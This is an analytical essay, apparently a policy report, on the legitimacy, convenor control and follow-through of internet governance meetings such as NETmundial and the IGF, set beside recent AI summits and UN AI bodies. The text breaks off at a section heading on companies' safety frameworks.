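Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, add process legitimacy, which they call "throughput". It depends on whether decision-makers are accountable and whether their work is transparent, inclusive and open. Many scholars assume that good results can make up for weak participation, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood say that good process can't make up for a lack of either, but that bad process can cast doubt on both.

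These ideas come from the study of democracies and the European Union, and they fit international meetings imperfectly. Scharpf warns that majority rule is legitimate only within a demos, a political community whose members accept being outvoted. The world's internet users are not such a community, which is one reason to seek consensus rather than vote.

Participation in both kinds of meeting favours people who can afford to come. Brazil and the United States sent the most people to NETmundial. Of the next 19 countries, nine were in the UN's group of Western European and similar states and only one was in Africa, according to Brown and colleagues. The organisers set up a travel fund about three weeks before the meeting, and applicants heard back so late that many looked for other money or gave up. The IGF has a similar imbalance, with Western Europeans and North Americans outnumbering people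 from every other region except the host's.

Standing forums have an advantage in accountability because the people in charge can expect questions the following year. NETmundial's committees disbanded. They came closest to answering for their work at the IGF in Istanbul that September, where committee members and drafting chairs discussed the meeting with other participants. But a standing forum can be opaque too. In 2016 Brown and colleagues were still asking the IGF to publish the names of everyone nominated to its advisory group and their nominators.

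Output is the hardest to judge, partly because people disagree about which problem a meeting should solve. A government worried about biological weapons and one that can't afford computing power could reasonably reach opposite verdicts on the same AI agreement.

### A survey of NETmundial's participants

The best evidence on how participants saw NETmundial comes from an online survey that the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of civil society groups, ran with two partners. The researchers wrote to everyone who had registered, including people who took part remotely, and received 210 replies. After removing incomplete replies and those from people who had not taken part, they had 167.

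Brown and colleagues put the 167 respondents at about 27 per cent of participants, but they are less than 14 per cent of the 1,229 people the study counts as attending. By the study's own figures, civil society made up 35 per cent of respondents but 18.1 per cent of attendees, while governments made up 11 per cent of respondents but 38.5 per cent of attendees. Thirteen respondents had belonged to the drafting groups in São Paulo, and one of the researchers had sat on NETmundial's executive committee. The results therefore reflect the views of a well-informed minority in which civil society was overrepresented.

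| Respondents' view | Share |
| --- | --- |
| It helped to have a draft before the meeting | 89% |
| The committees "definitely" or "somewhat" reinforced multistakeholder participation | 88% |
| There was too little time for contributions in São Paulo | 69% |
| There should have been a second round of public comment | 58% |
| Rough consensus was the right way to adopt the text | 55% |
| The drafting in São Paulo was transparent enough | 42% (35% disagreed) |
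| Different groups had equal representation in the drafting groups | 27% |

Approval was highest for the early, open stages and fell for stages closer to the final wording. Forty-seven per cent of respondents did not know who had written the first draft. Most respondents had played no part in choosing the committee members who were supposed to represent them, and only about half thought those members had kept them informed.

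The 55 per cent who accepted rough consensus are a narrow majority. That level of support would probably not count as rough consensus by the standards of the engineers who invented the method.

### Whose views reached the text?

APC's partner DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats in internet policy, tried to answer this question without relying on opinions. Its researchers used software to compare 181 of the written contributions with the final statement. They approved a vocabulary of almost 5,000 terms, in which the software found sets that tended to occur together. It treated each set as a topic and each document as a mixture of topics. A contribution counted as close to the statement if the two had similar mixtures.

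In the text-mining, governments' contributions were closest to the statement on average, and those from civil society and companies were well behind. Survey respondents also thought that the statement served governments best. The survey and the text-mining gave different results for civil society. Respondents believed it had done worst, and 38 per cent wanted it to have had more influence, while 35 per cent wanted companies to have had less. Yet the single closest contribution came from a civil society group, the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, followed by those of Poland and Argentina. Brown and colleagues say in one passage that academics came last in the text-mining, and in another that business did.

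They suggest that unequal power and unclear procedures may have affected respondents' perceptions. A simpler explanation is that the software measured vocabulary, while respondents judged whether they had got what they wanted. A contribution demanding net neutrality and one opposing it would share many terms. Governments may also have scored well because the drafters borrowed wording that diplomats had already agreed elsewhere, in which case the similarity doesn't show that the governments' contributions changed anything.

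The contributions also date from before the first draft, so the comparison can't show who won the later arguments, including those over edits on the last afternoon. Civil society lost several of these arguments. Its members were also over-represented in the survey. Neither method measures influence well. A better method would trace particular demands from the contributions through each draft to the final text.

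### The recorded dissents

The standing ovation recorded in NETmundial's official transcript may overstate the enthusiasm in the hall. According to Global Voices' *NETmundial Closes With Thorny Issues Left Unaddressed* (2014), the exhausted audience received the text largely in silence, with scattered applause and a partial standing ovation. Applause is also a poor measure of consent, because nobody can tell how many people didn't clap.

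Russia's delegate spoke first and complained mainly about the process. The delegate said that nobody had explained how the organisers formed the drafting committee or how it chose among comments, that some rules had changed during the meeting, and that the drafters had ignored every Russian suggestion. On substance, the delegate argued that the text would confirm the power of countries with the main internet hubs to collect everyone else's information, and said Russia would not consider implementing it. The survey and the committee's unpublished drafting guidelines support some of the complaint about process.

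India's objection was milder but harder to answer. Its delegation had received the revised text "just a little while ago" and found new elements with far-reaching consequences. The delegate had no mandate to accept them without consulting the government and others at home. India did not want to block adoption, but would have preferred a chair's summary. A delegate's consent carries weight because the government has authorised it, and a government can't authorise anyone to accept a text it hasn't seen.

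Cuba's delegate thought these discussions belonged in the UN, and listed omissions that included the WSIS agreements and the right to development. India's delegate listed democratic and transparent governance among the missing principles. However, extracts in Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on UN Sustainable Development* (2014) show that the final statement covers all of these. The likeliest explanation is that the delegates barely had time to read it. That would support India's complaint about the process but weaken both countries' complaints about the content.

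Niels ten Oever then spoke for a group of civil society organisations. They were disappointed that the statement did not endorse net neutrality or condemn mass surveillance strongly enough, and wanted legal safeguards in the passage on intermediaries. The Just Net Coalition, another civil society alliance, thought the original draft had put companies on too equal a footing with governments, and was pleased that the drafters had changed this. It also accused vested interests of controlling key committees.

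Ermert (2014), in *NETmundial Internet Governance Meeting Closes With Less Than “Rough Consensus”*, overstates the disagreement by reporting that the civil society group as a whole had not agreed to the text. Stephanie Perrin, a civil society member of the high-level committee, shared the group's disappointment but also congratulated the hosts and admitted that other groups in the room would not have welcomed civil society's proposals.

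Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project after the São Paulo meeting, concluded that the statement "commands international legitimacy" because only three governments had distanced themselves from it. But one of the three, India, had more than a sixth of the world's population, and other governments may have kept quiet because the text was non-binding. A reader who replied to Mueller doubted that any official in São Paulo had a mandate to contradict the WSIS texts, which heads of state had formally declared.

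### Can unelected drafters speak for a community?

The preamble to the NETmundial statement describes a "bottom-up, open, and participatory process involving thousands of people". The 188 contributions, 280 online commenters and 1,229 attendees add up to fewer than 1,700 even if nobody appears twice, so "thousands" depends on counting remote participants or the members of contributing organisations. Either way, the participants were a tiny, self-selected share of the world's internet users. The 2024 consultation for NETmundial+10 drew 154 submissions, according to DNSRF's *Making sense of the Internet*, so interest has not grown much since.

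A new institution needs people to write its rules, and somebody has to choose those people. If a committee chooses them, somebody has to choose the committee, and so on without end. Mueller and Wagner call this the bootstrapping problem. An established parliament avoids it because it already has an electorate and election rules that people accept.

An international business association put forward five people to represent the world's companies on the steering committee of 1net, the coalition that picked many of NETmundial's committee members. All five were Americans working for US companies, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Five civil society networks formed a nominating committee, and groups outside it soon complained about the process. Mueller and Wagner think business groups found it easier to appear united because they argued less in public.

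Elections would help only where someone can define the electorate. Brazil's internet steering committee has had elected civil society members since 2004, but it serves one country. Mueller suggested giving governments, companies, civil society and engineers 50 seats each at NETmundial, with everyone else free to observe and comment at set times. That would have balanced the groups but would not have settled who should fill the seats.

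Defenders of NETmundial can reply that its open consultations partly made up for the lack of elections, since few national legislatures show so clearly who asked for what. The Just Net Coalition argued, however, that the parties with the most resources, often the United States and big business, can easily determine the outcome of such a process. They can send experienced negotiators to every session, and they know which points they will refuse to concede.

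One civil society participant told Brown and colleagues that NETmundial was acceptable as "a policy process" but should not become "the global governance process". This seems right, and it follows from Scharpf's point that the need for legitimacy grows with the stakes. The drafters could fairly claim to have found wording that most participants could accept, but not that internet users had agreed to it.

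A non-binding text can still gain authority later. Some observers told Third World Network that frequent citation would give the statement persuasive force, and by 2016 several UN texts had cited it. When officials quote it as the view of the internet community, they rely on consent that nobody gave.

### Does a seat for every state settle the matter?

Although NETmundial was a multistakeholder meeting, Rousseff, its host, used her opening speech to defend the UN principle of equality among states. She called it a basic rule of international relations and argued that governments should therefore take part on an equal footing with one another.

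In theory, a UN text has a chain of consent that NETmundial lacked. Voters choose a government, the government instructs its diplomats, and parliament can hold the government responsible for what the diplomats agree to. Scharpf similarly traces the legitimacy of agreements between European governments to national democracy.

The chain breaks where voters cannot remove their government. Even in a democracy it can be weak, because few people choose a government for its internet or AI policy, and a ministry may have its own interests. Mueller and Wagner give the example of India, whose foreign ministry usually favoured government control of the internet. India nevertheless voted against the ITU's revised telecommunications treaty in 2012 because Indian companies and civil society groups pressed it to. Those groups had a way to lobby the delegation, which people in many countries do not have.

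Equality among states is also different from equality among people. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. People outside government have little direct say and will have no part in approving the Global Dialogue's "common understandings" in 2027.

Initiatives outside the UN have often left out most countries. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, 68 had joined some, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none.

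The count shows who had joined a particular set of initiatives, and it would look different if the advisory body had included UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The finding is therefore about exclusion from smaller groups, and doesn't mean that 118 countries had taken no part in any international work on AI.

Participation has widened since then. Tanner and colleagues describe the July 2026 Dialogue as the first international AI forum where all 193 UN members sat at the same table. All 193 were entitled to attend, but about 30 appear to have sent no delegation. Even if every absent country was among the 118 left out in 2024, well over 80 of those 118 came to Geneva. But attending is not the same as joining an agreement, and the Dialogue has not yet produced one. Nobody seems to have repeated the original count, so it is unclear how many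 countries remain outside the smaller initiatives.

### A few capable states, or all of them?

The case for small meetings is that the participants can keep the promises they make. A handful of countries and companies build the most capable AI models, so only they can agree to test or withhold them. Inviting another 150 governments would add many possible objections but hardly anyone able to carry out the agreement. Scharpf notes more generally that each additional actor with a veto reduces a government's capacity to act, and Mueller and Wagner note that small, similar groups agree faster.

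Scharpf also suggests how a small agreement could be legitimate. Groups of willing EU states could adopt common rules that apply only to themselves. They would not need the consent of other states, which would keep their freedom. Similarly, a few governments could start testing AI models without waiting for the rest, and if the tests prevented a disaster, people everywhere would benefit. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* adds the practical advantage that, with several centres of effort, a failure at one need not stop the others.

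Decisions about AI rarely affect only those who make them. A company can release a model in one country and have users in a hundred others within a day. A small group also decides which problems get attention. The governments at Bletchley focused on extreme risks, whereas governments writing to the Global Dialogue prioritized computing power and skills.

Supporters of universal meetings argue that people affected by AI should have a say in how it is governed. A UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* warns that AI's effects may be imposed on most people "without their having any say". There is also a practical argument that if only a few countries accept a rule, developers can move to a country that doesn't, and that governments are more likely to enforce a rule they helped to write.

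But a universal meeting may reach agreement only by requiring very little of anyone. The states that would have to change most can refuse, as the United States has done at the UN, and the other states cannot inspect or test models in their place. A text that every government accepted but that had no effect on developers would have strong input legitimacy and almost no output legitimacy.

Which kind of meeting has the better claim to legitimacy therefore depends on whom a decision affects, and one text can contain some decisions that affect only the participants and others that affect outsiders. The companies at Seoul needed nobody else's consent to promise safety frameworks, since the promise concerned their own conduct. But a company that sets its own threshold for intolerable risk also decides how much danger people in other countries must live with, and those people had no part in the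 decision.

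## How far does the convenor control the result?

A meeting can be open to everyone and still produce roughly what its convenor wanted. Somebody has to send the invitations, choose the subjects, write the first draft, decide whether people have agreed and look after the result. The influence that comes with these jobs becomes capture when the convenor uses it for its own benefit at the participants' expense.

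### Five channels of control

| Channel | What the convenor can do | What would point to capture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invitations | Choose who attends, sits on committees or receives travel money | The convenor leaves out likely opponents |
| Agenda | Choose the subjects, the speakers and their time | A subject that many participants raised, and that embarrasses the convenor, disappears |
| Drafting | Write the first version or make the last changes | The text changes in the convenor's favour when others can no longer comment |
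| Ruling that agreement exists | Declare consensus and decide when objectors speak | The chair declares agreement although a large share of participants object |
| Ownership of the follow-up | Decide which body carries the result forward | The convenor gives the work to a body it controls, against what participants agreed |

A result that resembles the convenor's wishes is weak evidence of control, because the participants may have wanted the same thing. Donations and friendly committee members show only that someone had an opportunity to influence the result. A change in the text that can be traced to a named person or organisation is much better evidence. A convenor that fails to get what it publicly asked for probably did not control the meeting.

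### What Brazil and ICANN controlled at NETmundial

Brazil and the internet's technical bodies, including ICANN, designed NETmundial's committees, paid for the meeting and filled many of the important posts. Brown and colleagues record that Brazil's communications ministry chose the governments on the high-level committee, and that Almeida, the Brazilian chair, appointed the four co-chairs. The co-chair for civil society had no established record in internet governance, which hurt the event's credibility in that person's home country. CGI.br, Brazil's internet steering committee, invited three of the five working-session chairs shortly before the event.

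Governments had 26 of the 31 speaking slots at the opening ceremony, although everyone queued on equal terms in the working sessions. Google, which had a strong interest in the text, paid for some civil society participants from developing countries to travel to São Paulo, through a fund that the Association for Progressive Communications administered. Some of these participants were likely critics of Google, so the funding could have earned it goodwill, but it also widened participation.

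Brown and colleagues conclude that the lack of clear procedures left "a lot of process-steering power to the host", and that powerful participants usually gain most from unclear rules. This is a fair criticism of the process, but it doesn't show that the hosts got the text they wanted.

### The last changes to the text

The best evidence comes from the high-level committee's meeting on the final afternoon, shortly before the closing session. Observers could watch, but only members of the committee had a formal role in reviewing the text. Brown and colleagues name the source of four changes:

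| Subject | What changed | Who asked for it | A convenor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICANN's structure | Weaker wording on separating the IANA functions from ICANN's policy-making | ICANN | Yes |
| Mass surveillance | Some of the text removed | US government | No |
| Stakeholders' roles | A reference to their "respective roles and responsibilities" added | Brazilian government | Yes |
| Liability of intermediaries | Limits on liability linked to economic growth, which some read as a reference to enforcing copyright | French government | No |

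The change of wording that ICANN requested comes closest to capture. ICANN hosted the process that made policy on domain names and ran the registries that put the policy into effect. Separating these roles would have provided a check on ICANN once US oversight ended, so ICANN had an obvious interest in the wording. It had helped to set up and pay for the meeting, and its chief executive was a co-chair. It asked for the change after public comment had closed.

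No published account describes how the other committee members reacted, so it is unclear whether ICANN won the argument or benefited from its position. Most members may have agreed with it, or they may have given way because the closing session was already late.

Brazil's request was less self-serving, because the phrase "respective roles" helped governments in general. Governments like the phrase because the Tunis Agenda reserves public policy for states. The final statement also says these roles should be interpreted flexibly, which weakens the point.

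The changes made by the United States and France show the influence of powerful guests rather than of the convenor. Both sat on the committee because Brazil had invited them, and most other governments had no seat. India did have one, which makes its complaint about unexpected new elements a little less convincing, unless its representative also first saw them that afternoon.

### Did the host make agreement possible?

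Defenders of the hosts can reply that there would have been no text without them. Brazil had publicly criticised American surveillance but had a long-established multistakeholder committee at home, so both camps had some reason to trust it. Its diplomats supplied wording that other governments could accept. Brown and colleagues also agree that flexible procedures are crucial when time is short, provided they do not damage the integrity of the process.

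Brazil's defeats support this reply, since a host determined to capture the meeting would be unlikely to give up two of its own aims. Rousseff had named net neutrality as a principle in a speech to the UN, but the meeting left it out. She had called the summit because of American spying, yet a committee chaired by her own communications minister let the United States remove text on surveillance.

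The reply is a weaker defence of ICANN, because it works only if ICANN might otherwise have rejected the statement, and there is no sign of that.

Brazil wanted to end with a success, the one interest it had that could conflict with the participants' interests. Almeida asked for applause before he mentioned that anyone wanted to object. A host with its prestige at stake is badly placed to judge whether people agree. But only a few participants recorded objections, so his ruling was probably defensible, though he should have mentioned the objections before he asked for applause.

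### The dispute over the follow-up

The NETmundial statement contained a request for existing organisations to take its work forward. But on 28 August 2014, the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of executives and politicians, presented a new "NETmundial Initiative" in Geneva. According to an article on the internet industry site CircleID, the Forum had developed the plan largely with ICANN.

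Chehadé argued that the initiative would find solutions to internet problems and relieve the pressure on ICANN to expand beyond its technical remit. He also said it would support the IGF and have no authority over ICANN. ICANN would therefore help to create a body to apply the NETmundial principles, but that body could not apply them to ICANN.

Civil society participants in Geneva associated the World Economic Forum with exclusion and elitism. Business was lukewarm too. Joseph Alhadeff of Oracle complained about a lack of transparency and pointed out that putting companies on a guest list was not the same as consulting them. Larry Strickling, the US official in charge of the IANA functions, warned that the project would fail unless it dealt with civil society's concerns, and a few minutes later Chehadé urged everyone to work fast.

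ICANN and CGI.br formally launched the initiative on 6 November, with the World Economic Forum as host. Julia Pohle, an internet governance researcher, describes a planned council of 20 members with five permanent seats, which critics compared to the UN Security Council. After protests, the founders backed away from permanent seats and let each group choose its own representatives. The Internet Society and the Just Net Coalition still declined to take part.

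The initiative is a stronger case of capture than the text. Two of NETmundial's convenors attached its name to a body that the participants hadn't asked for, and at first planned to choose its council themselves. But the initiative had no power over anyone, and organisations that objected could refuse to join.

### Hosts and companies at the AI summits

Governments settled most of the AI summits' main texts before the meetings, and no list of late changes like NETmundial's is available for these summits. NETmundial may therefore look more open to capture partly because its records are better. For the AI summits, the evidence of the convenor's control is mostly about invitations and the agenda.

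Britain chose the subject and the guests at Bletchley Park, and kept both narrow. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* notes that civil society participation was limited. Britain had given a public reason for the narrow subject, but its choices also suited its aim of leading on AI safety. These choices had a large effect on the result, although Britain could not have made the United States or China sign the declaration.

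In Paris, France's interests were more obviously commercial. It used the summit to announce large investments in France, while the joint statement dealt with wider access to AI. France gained more from the publicity around the summit than from the agreed text. It used its position as host similarly at the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that leaders had a working lunch with executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral to discuss regulation and AI infrastructure. They call the invitation unprecedented. It gave the companies access that no campaign group is reported to have had, but we can't tell from this what the companies obtained.

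Complaints of "corporate capture" were loudest at New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo report that the panel where Alondra Nelson criticised the exclusion of civil society was in a distant room, in the last session of the last day. It was also the summit's only all-women panel. The journalist Karen Hao argued on the same panel that companies were gaining control over the meaning of words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". For example, a government that builds public services on a closed AI system may call the result sovereign although it can't inspect the system.

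Strictly speaking, this complaint is about companies influencing a convenor, since India called the meeting and drew up the programme. The evidence shows executives had prominent places and critics had poor ones. Alanoca and Okolo identify no agreed wording that a company added or removed, so the case for capture depends on the agenda.

Switzerland has tried to deal with the problem in advance. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council expected to pay for the 2027 summit partly through sponsorship. In August 2026 it said that sponsors' money would not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The promise does not mention invitations, places on stage or events outside the official programme, which are probably what sponsors want most. Outsiders could check the promise more easily if the government published what each sponsor gave and received in return.

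Civil society groups want a more active safeguard. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) summarises an online workshop that the group held with the Swiss communications office on 6 May. Participants asked for a formal role in setting the agenda and an explanation of how their suggestions affected decisions. They also wanted travel money and help with visas so that people invited to Geneva could get there.

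### Appointments, donors and hosts at the IGF

The IGF produces no agreed text for anyone to control, but people can still influence who speaks and on what topics. The UN Secretary-General appoints the Leadership Panel and the advisory group that plans the programme. His decision to suspend the advisory group's usual rotation of members for 2025 shows how much discretion he has.

Brown and colleagues proposed limiting the Secretary-General's discretion in choosing the advisory group's chair. A nominating committee drawn from all the groups would send him a list of candidates and publish it, and the post would rotate among groups and regions. He would still make the final choice, but everyone could see which candidates he had passed over.

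Donors have a less visible form of influence. The IGF secretariat depends on their money, so its staff have a reason to avoid offending them. A large donor might get what it wants without asking. This self-restraint by staff would be hard to prove, because it leaves no trace in the accounts.

Host countries have imposed the bluntest restrictions. At the WSIS summit in Tunis in 2005, Tunisian police stopped civil society groups from meeting to plan an alternative event. State television also cut off a speech by the Swiss president, who was criticising governments that imprison people for what they write online. Whoever controls the venue can also restrict what is displayed there. At the 2009 IGF in Egypt, UN security staff removed a poster for a book on internet censorship that mentioned China's filtering system.

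Brazil allowed peaceful protests at NETmundial, making the ad hoc summit more open in this respect than some UN meetings. Brown and colleagues urged the IGF to allow them too. The IGF moves to a new country each year, so a repressive host controls only one meeting, but the secretariat has to keep finding volunteer hosts and can't easily turn them down.

### How independent is the Scientific Panel?

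Governments were arguing about the Panel's independence before it existed. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the Panel worked and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. There was wide agreement on protecting the Panel from big technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States.

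At the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, governments approve the summary of each report line by line, which gives them a chance to weaken it. They also set the rules on conflicts of interest and on how scientists prepare reports. The AI Panel's leaders have to write their own rules, so fewer governments can interfere, but there are also fewer outside checks on the Panel's conduct.

UN offices may also influence the result. According to Oweke, they compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to strengthen their mandates. He reports that member states did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the Panel's secretariat, and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies. The office still coordinates the secretariat. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the office has its own policy mandate,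 and they call for a firewall between it and the Panel's scientific work.

Tucker and colleagues also criticise the Panel's first report for naming its donors without giving the amounts or conditions, and for including no declarations of members' interests. The General Assembly requires members to disclose their conflicts, but disclosure to the UN does not make them public. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

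They say that these gaps are "not evidence of capture". Dignum has some reason to want the Panel to succeed, since she sat on the advisory body that recommended it. The group is more suspicious of the report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. That evidence is mixed, because the report also covers inequality between countries at length.

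In September the British newspaper Byline Times took the accusation further in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties are a good reason to publish full declarations of interest. To show capture, someone would also have to identify a finding that the Panel softened, omitted or added for a donor's benefit.

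### Company chiefs on the ITU's AI commission

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, launched the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) described it as an attempt to connect the executives who build advanced AI with political leaders. Its co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce. The ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is permanent vice-chair, and the ITU provides the secretariat, according to its *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*.

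ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists 44 founding members, 27 of them from companies or investment funds, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Eight represent national governments and six represent international organisations. The other three come from a mobile industry association, a group of business leaders and a foundation concerned with technology and ethics. None is there as an academic, and only the foundation resembles a civil society organisation.

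More than 45 organisations and experts objected in the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, 2026). They asked for seats on the commission and wanted the ITU to explain how it related to the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. They praised the Dialogue's co-chairs for including civil society. They cited NETmundial's principles in support, including the reference to "respective roles and responsibilities" that Brazil had requested on the last afternoon.

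Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert who signed the letter, supported including such groups for a practical reason. In Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, she argued that organisations working with vulnerable people are the quickest to hear from people harmed by AI. Company executives may learn of this harm late, or have reasons to play it down.

One of the commission's tasks is to examine how much intervention is needed to ensure that companies develop AI responsibly, yet several members run or represent companies that such intervention would affect. The ITU would presumably defend their membership on the grounds that the commission needs people who can act. The commission can only issue non-binding "calls to action", whereas executives can open access to computing power or change their products.

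The ITU also benefits from the commission, which gives it a regular meeting with heads of state and some of the world's richest companies at a time when UN bodies are competing for money and responsibility for AI. Content Engine's *Geneva becomes world’s capital of AI in July* notes that the ITU already helps to lead the Global Dialogue's secretariat. The ITU clearly controls the commission's invitations, and it used that control to give companies a majority. The commission has produced too little so far to tell whether its advice will favour companies.

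One version of the AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* page lists civil society among the groups it brings together. In another version, the commission leaves civil society out of that sentence but promises that new commissioners will bring a wider range of perspectives. Only appointments from civil society and universities would answer the complaint.

### What permanence closes and what it opens

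Permanence offers the most protection against a convenor that wants to declare agreement too early. The IGF avoids the problem by adopting no text. When governments negotiate common understandings for the Global Dialogue in 2027, the co-chairs will find it hard to have a text adopted by applause before anyone has objected. A written mandate also makes it harder for a convenor to take over the follow-up. For example, the Panel has to present its report to the Dialogue, and the co-chairs could not move that discussion to Davos.

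Drafting is less secure because scientists on the Panel and diplomats in a UN negotiation can both work out of public view. Anyone trying to trace a change may therefore learn less than observers did in São Paulo. A standing forum avoids the pressure of a single closing session, but being permanent doesn't by itself make public who asked for what.

A standing forum can admit far more people to its meetings while a few officials still choose its inner circle, so appointments and funding become the main routes to influence. Brazil, as a summit host, had control for about six months, whereas a UN office can select advisers, seek donors and shape programmes for decades. Unlike a summit host, the office also has an interest in protecting its own jobs and mandate. Changing the host every year does little to address this because the secretariat stays in place.

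Critics of a standing body have more time to correct problems than critics of an ad hoc summit. They can demand a seat before the next meeting, or ask governments to change the rules when the body's mandate comes up for review. Opponents of ICANN's late change at NETmundial had no second session to reverse it.

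## Are the promises kept after the meeting ends?

A convenor's influence over the wording matters only if somebody later acts on the words. NETmundial's participants mostly asked other organisations to act, while governments and companies at the AI summits mostly promised to act themselves. Much of what they wanted has happened, but it is often doubtful whether the meetings caused it.

### What counts as follow-through

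Supporters of a meeting often cite later documents that refer to its text, as several UN documents had referred to the NETmundial statement by 2016. But an author can cite a text without doing anything it asks. Adoption means more because a body with power does what the text asked, as when the General Assembly extends a mandate. People usually hope for changed behaviour, such as an intelligence agency collecting less data or a company holding back a dangerous model. Adoption doesn't guarantee this, since a company can adopt a safety policy and then ignore it.

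Even when behaviour changes after a meeting, the meeting may not have caused the change. A government may have made its decision before it arrived, so its promise was easy to keep. Or one event may have caused both the meeting and the change. Snowden's disclosures led to NETmundial, but they also led Americans to demand new surveillance laws, which they would have done even if Brazil hadn't hosted the meeting. A meeting is more likely to be the cause if people act just before a deadline it set, or if signatories behave differently from similar non-signatories.

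### What the G7 and G20 scores show

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has been scoring summit promises longer than any other group. After each summit its analysts, many of them students, choose a sample of commitments, often about twenty out of several hundred. Before the next summit they score each member on each commitment, giving +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. They then convert the average to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0 per cent, 0 becomes 50 and +1 becomes 100.

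G7 members score about 75 per cent on average by this method, and G20 members about 70 per cent. Because a partly kept promise counts as half, a score of 75 per cent can mean that members kept three promises out of four, or that they fully kept half and partly kept the other half. Members that had started on every promise but finished none would score 50 per cent.

The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels had earlier found much lower compliance, about 31 per cent, with the economic promises that G7 leaders made between 1975 and 1989. They used a different scale and often checked results, such as whether inflation had fallen, which governments only partly control. The Toronto analysts mostly check whether a government took action. The two figures measure different kinds of compliance, so both can be right.

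The Toronto scores have other weaknesses. They depend on which commitments the analysts choose and on what governments make public, and a year is too short for many policies. A government also gets full marks for things it was going to do anyway. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because they have agreed only to ones that require little change. A high score may likewise mean that leaders promised very little.

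### NETmundial's roadmap

The record of NETmundial's main requests looks good until one asks what would have happened without the meeting.

| Request | Result | Likely without NETmundial? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An IGF mandate longer than five years | Ten years in 2015, permanent in 2025 | Renewal very likely; the longer term less certain |
| Stable funding for the IGF | Not achieved, since donors still pay most of the cost | Does not arise |
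| IGF work between annual meetings | Achieved, and much expanded since | Probably, though perhaps more slowly |
| End of US oversight of the IANA functions, by September 2015 if possible | Achieved on 1 October 2016 | Very likely |
| Review of mass surveillance so that it respects privacy | Mixed: some limits in the United States, broad powers confirmed in Britain | Very likely |

The IGF's second mandate ran out in 2015, and the UN had already planned a review of WSIS for that year. Governments had renewed the forum once before, and few wanted to close it. NETmundial may have helped make the new term ten years instead of five, but the IGF's supporters were asking for a longer term anyway. It seems a stretch to credit NETmundial with the permanent mandate, which came eleven years after the meeting and followed a separate negotiation.

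Work between meetings has a similar history. Dynamic coalitions had existed since the IGF's early years, and a UN working group had asked the forum for more tangible results in 2012. The clearest sign of NETmundial's influence is the 2015 paper on connecting more people to the internet, because the organisers borrowed NETmundial's online commenting system, though it is less clear that they were following its roadmap.

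### The end of US oversight

NETmundial has a weak claim to the IANA handover, the result people most often associate with it. The US Commerce Department announced the planned handover on 14 March 2014, almost six weeks before the meeting opened. It also set the main conditions, which were that any plan have broad support and that governments not run the replacement. ICANN had begun consulting people on how to write the plan before the meeting in São Paulo. The target date of September 2015 came from the expiry of ICANN's contract with the department.

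A coordination group of 30 people, drawn from inside and outside ICANN's committees, started work in July 2014. The communities that used the registries wrote separate proposals, which the group combined. Meanwhile, Congress barred the Commerce Department from spending money on giving up its role, and the department extended the contract by a year. ICANN submitted the finished plan in March 2016. Four American states sued at the last moment to stop the handover, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it and the contract lapsed.

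The wording on separating the IANA functions from ICANN's policy-making, which ICANN had softened on NETmundial's last afternoon, turned out to matter little. The final plan moved the functions into Public Technical Identifiers, a new and legally separate affiliate that ICANN controls. It also gave ICANN's community the power to reject budgets and remove directors. Working groups negotiated these points over two years, and the NETmundial statement was not binding on them.

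NETmundial may still have helped by giving governments an early chance to applaud a handover to a body they would not control, and by showing Washington that a mixed group could finish a text. Both effects are plausible but hard to test. The dates support, at most, the claim that the meeting made an existing decision a little safer.

### Surveillance, and a roadmap without an owner

President Obama ordered some limits on foreign surveillance in January 2014, three months before NETmundial. In June 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It had to act because an appeals court had just ruled the programme unlawful and the law behind it was about to expire. Britain, by contrast, wrote bulk collection powers into a new law in 2016. At the UN, governments created an independent expert post on privacy in 2015, but Brazil and Germany had started the campaign that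 led to it in the General Assembly in 2013.

Nobody was responsible for the roadmap once the committees disbanded, and the requests that succeeded already had an institution working on them. Brown and colleagues note that participation in the mailing list of 1net, the coalition that helped organise the meeting, declined afterwards. The NETmundial Initiative, which ICANN and its partners set up to carry the work forward, wound down in 2016.

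### Did companies publish their safety frameworks?

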